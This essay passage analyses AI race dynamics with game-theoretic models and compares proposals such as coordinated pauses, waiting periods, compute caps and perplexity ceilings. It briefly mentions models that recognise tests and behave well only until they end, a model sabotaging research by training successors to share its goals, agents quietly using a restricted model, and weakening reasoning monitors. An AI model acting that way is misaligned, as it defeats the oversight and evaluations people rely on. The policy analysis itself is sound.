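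Export controls take time to change the size of a lead, because new rules affect the chips that companies will buy next year much more than the ones they already have. If superintelligence is ten years away, controls could determine how large the lead is when it gets close. But if it arrives in early 2028, as Jurkovic thinks it could, a group that wants to slow down will have to do so with roughly the lead it has now.

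## Whether rivals slow down in response

A group that slows down gains more time if outsiders slow down too, and less if they speed up. Frontier developers have rarely had a competitor slow down on purpose, so most arguments about how they would react rely on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players can each cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they both defect. If AI development is like this, a company that slows down gives its rival no reason to follow. Only something from outside the game, such as a law, can change the result.

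A *stag hunt* offers more hope for cooperation. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag should wait too, and one who expects the other to chase a hare should also chase one. Both outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. The hunters can therefore cooperate without anyone to punish defection, provided they have confidence in each other.

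Carlsmith thinks people assume too readily that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines a country that puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, since being first lowers the risk and gives it more control over the future. But if the rival won't rush, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

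A country's choice between rushing and going slowly depends on how much it wants to be in charge. Suppose it values a future it controls at 100 and extinction at zero. Rushing alone is then worth 50. Going slowly gives a 90% chance of a future in which neither country dominates, so it is the better choice if the country values that future at more than about 56. A government that thinks sharing power with its rival is nearly as bad as extinction would still rush.

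Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If a government keeps saying its opponents will obviously race, it gives them a good reason to race.

### How dangerous does AI have to be?

Grace describes a game in which a rival's response depends on how dangerous AI is. Two players each decide whether to build AI, and a player who builds loses 1. If only one builds and there is no catastrophe, the builder takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10. She sets *p* at 50%, but the game can be solved for any value.

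If both players build, neither takes anything from the other. Each loses 1 by building and has a probability *p* of losing another 10, so each expects −1 − 10*p*. A player who builds alone also loses 1, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses another 10 with probability *p*, for an expected total of 9 − 20*p*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10, either to the builder or to the catastrophe. If both abstain, neither gains or loses anything.

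| Your expected payoff | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| You abstain | −10 | 0 |

Against a rival who abstains, building pays if 9 − 20*p* is greater than zero, so *p* must be below 0.45. Against a rival who builds, it pays if −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, so *p* must be below 0.9. This gives three ranges:

- Below 0.45, each player does better by building whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
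- Between 0.45 and 0.9, each does best to copy the other, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 0.9, each does better by abstaining whatever the other does.

In the middle range, a player has to guess what the other will do. Abstaining is the better choice if the chance that the rival abstains is greater than 0.9/*p* − 1. With Grace's *p* of 50%, a player would need to be more than 80% sure that the rival will abstain, but with a *p* of 75%, anything over 20% would be enough. Two players who would both prefer to abstain may still both build because neither trusts the other enough.

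The 45% limit, below which the game is a prisoner's dilemma, comes from made-up payoffs. Few people put the risk that high, so under those payoffs the real world seems to be in the prisoner's dilemma. But Grace herself says that the loss from extinction is far more than ten times the cost of building AI. Suppose the catastrophe is a loss of 100 for each player and everything else stays the same. A player is then better off building alone only if *p* is below about 8%, so the stag hunt covers risks from about 8% to 90%. At a risk of 20%, a player should abstain if there is at least a 35% chance that the rival will too.

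Raising the stakes doesn't change the upper limit, because a player whose rival builds faces the catastrophe risk whether or not they build too. It makes restraint more attractive to a player who expects the other to hold back, but not to one who is sure the other will build. The lower limit of 8% falls inside the 5–10% range that the median researcher gave in Grace's survey, so people who roughly agree about the risk could still disagree about which game they are in.

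### When rivals disagree about the risk

In the game, both players have the same estimate of *p*, but real developers don't. With Grace's original payoffs, suppose one company puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would abstain if it trusted the first to abstain, but it knows the first will build, so it builds too.

An enforceable agreement would still help both companies, because the first expects to lose 1.5 in a race and nothing if neither builds. This holds only because Grace's players are evenly matched. If the first company thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the 10, it expects to gain about 2.3 by racing and has no reason to sign. Carlsmith considers this kind of player worse than anything in a prisoner's dilemma, since a player who doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless and also reject a deal that would bind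 everyone.

One reckless player may be enough to determine how fast everyone goes. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize much more than others, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. On this model, a pledge among companies that are already cautious would achieve very little.

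Good information could change the reckless player's mind and achieve much of what an agreement would, if building a certain kind of AI were clearly bad for whoever built it. Grace points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because people know that eating sand is bad for them. The July breach at OpenAI may have raised some people's estimates of the risk to the builder, though a developer that blames the breach on one company's carelessness has no reason to raise its own.

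### Slowing down when the rival won't

Grace also built a more complicated model, in which a careful developer can do best by slowing down as much as possible even though its rival is racing flat out. Each developer divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Her example uses these assumptions:

- AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
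- If there is a mediocre lock-in, the careful developer always picks a mildly good one, worth 5% as much as utopia. The rival has a 5% chance of picking one that is just as far below zero.
- If the AI is aligned, the careful developer reliably achieves the best outcome, and the rival has a 5% chance of a mildly bad one.
- Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts the careful developer's chance of being first from 50% to zero.
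- The rival does no safety work at all.
- Half of the careful developer's safety work also benefits the rival.

The careful developer shouldn't race here, even though AI is fairly safe and the rival is worse in every respect. Suppose utopia is worth 100 and doom zero, and unaligned AI leads to utopia in the remaining 86% of cases. If the careful developer puts everything into capabilities, the future is worth about 86.3 whoever wins. If it puts everything into safety, the rival certainly wins, but with AI that is halfway to being fully safe. This raises the value of the future to about 90.5 and cuts the chance of doom from 7% to 3.5%.

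The result depends on how much of the safety work reaches the rival. If none did, giving up the race would leave the future worth 86.3 again, and the careful developer would do better to divide its effort. A rival that spends nothing on safety might not bother to use another developer's methods, though it would probably adopt free ones that also made its product more reliable. Slowing down is more useful in this model if the developer publishes what it learns.

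The careful developer in this example also cares about the whole future and doesn't mind much who builds the AI. A company that mainly wants revenue gains only survival from a rival's well-aligned AI, so it would need another reason to slow down.

### Can one company's restraint spread?

Economists have looked for such a reason in models of firms that care only about their own profits. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

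The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, reports their finding that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, competitors should slow down too, and every firm may be better off. A catastrophe would hurt all the firms no matter who caused it, so each already has some reason to be careful, but each also fears losing the prize in the meantime. When a competitor slows down, an extra month of safety work is less likely to make the other firms lose the prize, so they can do more of it.

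The commitment has to be convincing because a firm could otherwise promise to slow down, wait for its rivals to relax, and then overtake them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support rules for the whole industry because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's self-interest can therefore lead it to support regulation that also benefits the public.

These results give the direction of the response but not its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that size for three companies that each start with half of their computing power in capability research. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that is best for the three companies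 together, the race would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

If only one company slows to that pace, which is nearly a halt, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves. The proportion is similar for a milder slowdown. If one company cuts its research share to 10%, it achieves 30% of the risk reduction that would result if all three did.

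Rivals don't always slow down in Gan's model. When one company holds back, the others become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. But their chances also become more sensitive to each month they gain, because the contest between them is closer to even. With three companies, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is worth more than three times what a company keeps without it. With four companies, the prize has to be worth more than eight times as much. If the prize is smaller, a slight slowdown by one company makes the others speed up.

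Gan's percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would put half their computing power into research. The model also leaves out copying. As the last section described, outsiders copy the leaders, so they slow down when the leaders stop. But the model shows how a company's restraint can influence its rivals and still achieve only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

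### Why firms may race at a loss

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100 to every firm, and is otherwise worth 60 to the winner. Winning is then worth −20 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if another firm builds it, staying out is worth −50 on average, because a firm that stays out faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Wioletta Dziuda explains that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

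This could explain why some chief executives publicly warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. In the example, a firm that expected all the others to stay out would stay out too, because zero is better than −20. This makes the situation a stag hunt, and if every firm trusted the others to keep an agreement to stay out, the agreement would need little enforcement.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less optimistic. It identifies a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which competition forces firms to deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. It rejects the idea, familiar from nuclear deterrence, that rivals will hold back if the shared catastrophe is big enough.

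Grace's game helps show when each view is right. With her original payoffs and a *p* of 80%, a player who expects the rival to build loses 9 by building and 10 by abstaining, so it builds, while a player who is confident that the rival will abstain also abstains. Fear of catastrophe therefore mainly restrains people who expect others to hold back. *Strategic Preemption* suggests well-designed legal liability as another deterrent, since a company that would have to pay for the damage has a reason to wait whatever its rivals do.

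Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but with fewer, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a race between only a few firms.

### The number of rivals and what they know

The best-known model of this kind is an older one from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

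Teams also have a level of *enmity*, written *e*. At zero, a team doesn't mind who wins. At one, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than one. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a *μ* of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

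| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. This effect dominates if skill matters enough. With a *μ* of 10 and full enmity, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

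Other models give different results on how the number of competitors affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms raises the risk. A year earlier, Polborn, one of those colleagues, had found that the big danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and that further competitors make everybody less reckless. Since the same economist reached opposite results with different assumptions, nobody should be very sure that either merging companies or breaking them up would make the race safer.

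Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leading team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This seems to count against the openness that most slowdown proposals require.

But the teams in the model make only one choice and can't react to each other afterwards. Knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners, while knowing whether a rival has kept a promise can let the team keep its own. An agreement to slow down mostly requires the second kind of knowledge, though in practice an inspector who checks for one kind will often learn the other.

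### Restraint alone and restraint together

Carlsmith distinguishes *individual restraint*, which a developer or country can exercise by itself, from *collective restraint*, in which several slow down because of some exchange between them or because an outside authority makes them. Individual restraint includes burning a lead and what he calls "dropping out of the race", which is slowing down even if it means falling behind.

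A developer might drop out because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if someone else will take the same risk. It might also hope to ease the pressure on others, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. It could still publish safety research, and would have more resources for it. Grace's more complicated model gives some support to dropping out if that research spreads.

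Individual restraint has the great advantage of not needing anyone else's agreement. It also concentrates power less, because it needs no central body to control who may build AI. But the developers who stay in the race are as dangerous as before, except for whatever they learn from the one who left.

Collective restraint can remove that danger, but someone has to organise it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about companies in the same country than about rival countries, since a main job of government is to solve problems that private firms can't solve alone. Even so, he is fairly pessimistic about whether domestic regulation will work. A law turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game by penalising companies that race. No world government exists to do this for countries, and he isn't sure that creating one would be a good idea even if it made AI safer. Countries would have to rely on treaties,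 inspection bodies and deterrence. He mentions that they could even build their data centres where the other side could attack them if cooperation broke down.

The other side can also make the first move. Grace observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would accept.

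### Promises and checking

A voluntary promise to slow down is hard to keep in Gan's model. The three companies together would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard, a measure of risk added up over the whole race, by 0.25%. A single company racing the others would need a cut of 8.3% to accept the same delay. Of those 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 make up for getting its money later, 0.5 arise because it bears only a third of the harm it might cause, and the other 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize. A company that had promised to move at the common pace would therefore gain by breaking its promise.

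In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and keep to it, so none can punish a rival that cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

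The result depends on the hazard the firms would face in a race, with almost the same three ranges as in Grace's game. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two level firms can't keep pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. In between, pacing and constant racing are both equilibria.

With an *α* of 2, a *β* of 1 and a *g* of one half, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9, and two firms that start level, with their AI exactly as advanced as safety allows, each earn about 16% more by pacing together forever than by racing. But one firm can't turn a race into joint pacing just by slowing down first. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

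Pacing can hold because each firm threatens to race if the other does, but secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose safety advances at half a firm's top speed, and the firm can race in secret for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead worth three months of full-speed development. If the hazard is moderate, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any amount of secrecy, and if it is too low, pacing fails even with perfect openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy.

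They also find that pacing is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster and when firms care more about the future. A company whose investors want quick returns is a less reliable partner, even if its managers are honest about the risk.

Doubt about a rival's motives can also keep firms racing. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), includes the possibility that a rival is "crazy" and will never stop. In one equilibrium neither firm ever stops, so neither sees any sign that the other has stopped, and each is right to keep racing given what it knows. A visible first step could matter a great deal here, provided the developer that takes it can tolerate its rival not following.

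Getting a rival to slow down may be harder between countries than between companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, first models the United States and China in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated encounters makes the rivalry worse, and so does adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Results about companies that meet repeatedly and can threaten to race may therefore not apply to governments, which can threaten to attack.

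Another approach is to make losing the race less bad for the losers. A *windfall clause* is a company's promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI. It lowers what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, because the losers also get something. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that if no clear leader has emerged, a clause can often be designed that in theory guarantees full safety and leaves every firm better off. For this to work, firms must want to join regardless of who else has joined, and must trust one another to pay. A company that believed it was about to win would probably find the offer less attractive, which is a reason to negotiate early.

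### How people play

A little evidence comes from people playing a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which anonymous pairs of participants acted for two companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" development. Games lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, and the players didn't know exactly when theirs would end. The player with the most development steps after the final round won.

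As the title says, players developed unsafely because they were falling behind. This fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams cut corners when they know they are weak. It also suggests that a leader could make a struggling rival less desperate by slowing down, but might become desperate itself if it slowed down for too long.

A game between strangers leaves out almost everything a frontier developer would consider, including investors, governments and the possibility of talking to the other side. The players also knew the rules and agreed on what winning meant, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous AI is and can't easily see what their rivals are training. This probably makes restraint harder for developers than for the players, but developers can also sign contracts, admit inspectors and ask for laws.

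## Ways to slow AI development and how much delay each buys

Developers who agree to slow down still have to decide what each will stop doing, when they will stop, and how the others will know. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sorts proposals by whether the slowdown is conditional, what safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what someone would have to check. The delay depends largely on which inputs are restricted, because a rule slows AI mainly by taking away something researchers would have used, such as chips, staff time or the help of a better AI model.

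### Pausing after a failed test

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme in which one developer's bad test result stops work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
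3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause covers more than one training run. Participating developers also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research so that others can't quickly build the same thing. They therefore can't release frontier models as open weights.

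The scheme could be voluntary, backed only by public pressure. Developers could also sign an agreement, all use the same auditor, or wait for a law to require it. A shared auditor, rather than the developers, could pass on the bad news, which Alaga and Schuett think might avoid some of the antitrust problems. To check compliance, they suggest whistleblower programmes, or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff.

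The hard part is deciding what counts as a failure. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but "sufficiently" leaves the threshold largely undefined. It has to be high enough to avoid constant industry-wide pauses but low enough to catch dangerous models. Alaga and Schuett also don't define which models are "similar", and a developer whose rival has just failed a test has a strong incentive to say that its own model is different.

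This makes it impossible to say how much delay the scheme would cause. There would be none if no model fails, but if one fails and the fix takes ten weeks, every developer that admits to having a similar model would be delayed by ten weeks. The tests may also become less reliable, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only until it is over. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects coming models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

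A company that pauses alone can avoid some of the difficulty of defining a pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that it can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, then work with other companies to adapt the definition. In his version, the company moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. He disputes that it is always easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, and he doubts that companies tend to do that.

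### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts what a developer does with a model it has already trained. Amodei's proposed law would require one for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than its predecessors. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and covers each model that advances the frontier. It bars only using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company can still sell the model or use it for safety research.

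In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research and also delay the point when a model capable of sabotaging AI research is in a position to do so, for instance by training its successor to share its goals.

The delay from a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of research at the staff's original speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once the staff may use it. With no waiting period, the second model arrives six months after the first, the third three months later, and the fourth six weeks after that. During a waiting period, the staff keep using an older model and work at half the speed the new one would allow, so each short wait delays the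 next model by half the length of the wait.

| Waiting period | Second model (months after the first) | Third model | Fourth model | Delay to the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | none |
| 14 days | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 3 weeks |
| 75 days | 7.3 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 3.8 months |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 months |

The delays add up from one model to the next, so a waiting period postpones later milestones by more than earlier ones. The delay is small if AI contributes little to research. If each new model made research only 10% faster, a 75-day wait would delay progress by about a week.

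The AI Futures Project uses a much more detailed model to estimate how far each rule would delay two milestones. The first is AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate that research. The second is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

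These figures are medians, and Lifland describes the uncertainty around them as high. For the longer period, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. A real law might cover only large improvements, so a developer could avoid it by making a series of small ones. A developer could also keep a model officially "in training" while its staff used unfinished versions.

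Lifland thinks inspectors checking compliance with a waiting period would need the same verified accounts of computing power that Larsen and Dean want for a cap.

### Is 14 days too short?

When Olle Häggström criticised Amodei's September essay that month, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 km/h. He found Anthropic's later offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless, and in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he corrects the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

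Häggström calculates that six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. He admits that this assumes no progress during the waits. Under the assumptions in the table above, staff would keep working at half speed, and the gain would be only 42 days. Lifland's estimates are lower still, so Häggström's figure is more likely too high than too low.

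Häggström also objects that Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt that period without guarantees that competitors will too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. They disagree about the effects of unilateral slowing as well as about ethics, since Amodei worries about who would take the lead.

A trial can be useful even if it gains little time. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and Lifland, who wants a far longer period, says it seems good for practising the technique. In two weeks Anthropic could find out whether its researchers can separate safety work from capability work, whether its AI agents quietly use the new model anyway, and whether embedded evaluators can tell. It would be much better to discover any problems now than during a nine-month wait, when the delay would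 matter more.

But a short trial can't show whether the company would keep waiting while a rival overtook it, which is the main doubt about longer periods. The reply also justifies only the first few trials, because if Anthropic can run a 14-day wait smoothly, it has less excuse for keeping the period that short.

### Capping computing power for research

A computing cap limits the share of its chips that a company may use to make AI models more capable. It takes effect on a fixed date, regardless of test results. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and say they aren't very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

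A formula shows roughly how a cap works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Labour includes the work of AI models as well as people. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its chips for research. If it cut that share and labour stayed the same, the rate of progress would fall by a smaller percentage than research computing. But the AI models also run on those chips, so a cap on research computing reduces their labour too. If AI does all the work, progress falls in proportion to computing.

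| Share of chips for capability research | Research speed if labour stays the same | Research speed if labour falls equally |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 19% | 58% | 30% |
| 15% | 52% | 23% |
| 5% | 32% | 8% |

If the last stretch before superintelligence would take a year at full speed, a 15% cap that only halved the speed would add nearly another year. That is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though they used a different model.

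A cap on the percentage of chips used for research slows development less as companies buy more chips. A company that quadruples its chips can do nearly as much research with 15% of them as it could with 64% of its original stock. A percentage cap also lets the company with the most chips keep its advantage. A regulator could lower the percentage over time or cap the absolute amount of computing power used for research.

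Lifland and colleagues' August proposal instead set minimum shares for other uses. In their example, at least 70% of a company's computing would serve customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so that inspectors wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research. Few companies would want to label useful capability research as safety research if that meant giving it to their competitors. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a complete pause, which Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose with almost no preparation.

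To check a cap, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish audited accounts perhaps every two weeks, including descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies say don't advance capabilities. Larsen and Dean worry most about companies using computing power outside the system or labeling capability research as something else. They don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, and according to the formula above, it would be progressing about 16% faster than the rule allowed.

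Some of the necessary information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, and embedded evaluators are to monitor that division. Anthropic faces no cap now, so its snapshot is easier to trust than it would be if the company were trying to stay under one.

A cap frees chips for other uses, including safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take extra computing for safety research either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay AI, but in his baseline it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if most of the safety work comes early. That is nearly as good as the result of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

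This challenges Larsen and Dean's proposal to give customers most of the freed computing. However, the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every level of capability, so the rules can gain only limited time. The result also holds only if more chips can speed up safety research. A cap makes more sense if people lack time to understand the results, or governments lack time to act.

### Delaying a training run

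In late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lifland's modeling suggests that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Waiting six weeks gains so little because research continues. Staff can keep improving the algorithms, so the training run starts with better methods and perhaps more chips, and recovers most of the lost time. The company can also spend the six weeks improving the models it already has. If all capability research stopped for six weeks as well, the company would lose close to six weeks. Irving mentions both a pause on frontier training alone and one that also stops small-scale capability research, which would cause a much longer delay.

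An embedded evaluator could easily tell whether a large training run had started. Outsiders would find this harder than they might have thought. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A ban on training runs above that size would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

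The AI Futures Project's four estimates look like this together:

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Lasts throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automatic, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
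| 60–90-day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on research computing | Starts in January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

The milestones differ, and one group produced all the numbers, so a mistake in its assumptions about AI research could affect every row. The order is more believable than the exact figures because it follows from how much research each measure prevents. Only the cap comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. But by almost any estimate of their lead over China, a group of American companies could delay by two months and stay ahead, while a one-year delay would probably use up the whole lead.

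In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, write that they think caps on AI R&D compute are about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits. If one were much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

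### Ceilings on measured capability

A ceiling is a level of capability that developers agree not to exceed until they have met some safety condition, so they need a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* based on how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

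−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

*Perplexity* is the number *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss* when they measure it on a model that has finished only the first stage of training.

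Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more capabilities, including transformative ones, to appear as log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a replacement for the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because he expects those monitors to become less reliable.

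The pace of improvement makes this fairly urgent. Using measurements Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one. The recent rate is based on only some of the 13 models, so the estimate could easily change.

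A common limit on log-perplexity also needs a common unit of text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models' log-probabilities for the same passage both add up to −1,200, but one model divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model seems to be almost at the limit, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

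Developers could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and dividing by the number of characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could prepare such a test fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. If a model gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z in it, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but a subtler change to the training data or method might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research.

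Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep inventing better training algorithms without using them on a frontier model. A spy could then steal those algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. A waiting period has a similar weakness, since it leaves capable models that nobody has yet used for research. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into pretraining algorithms, but they support a perplexity limit even without that restriction.

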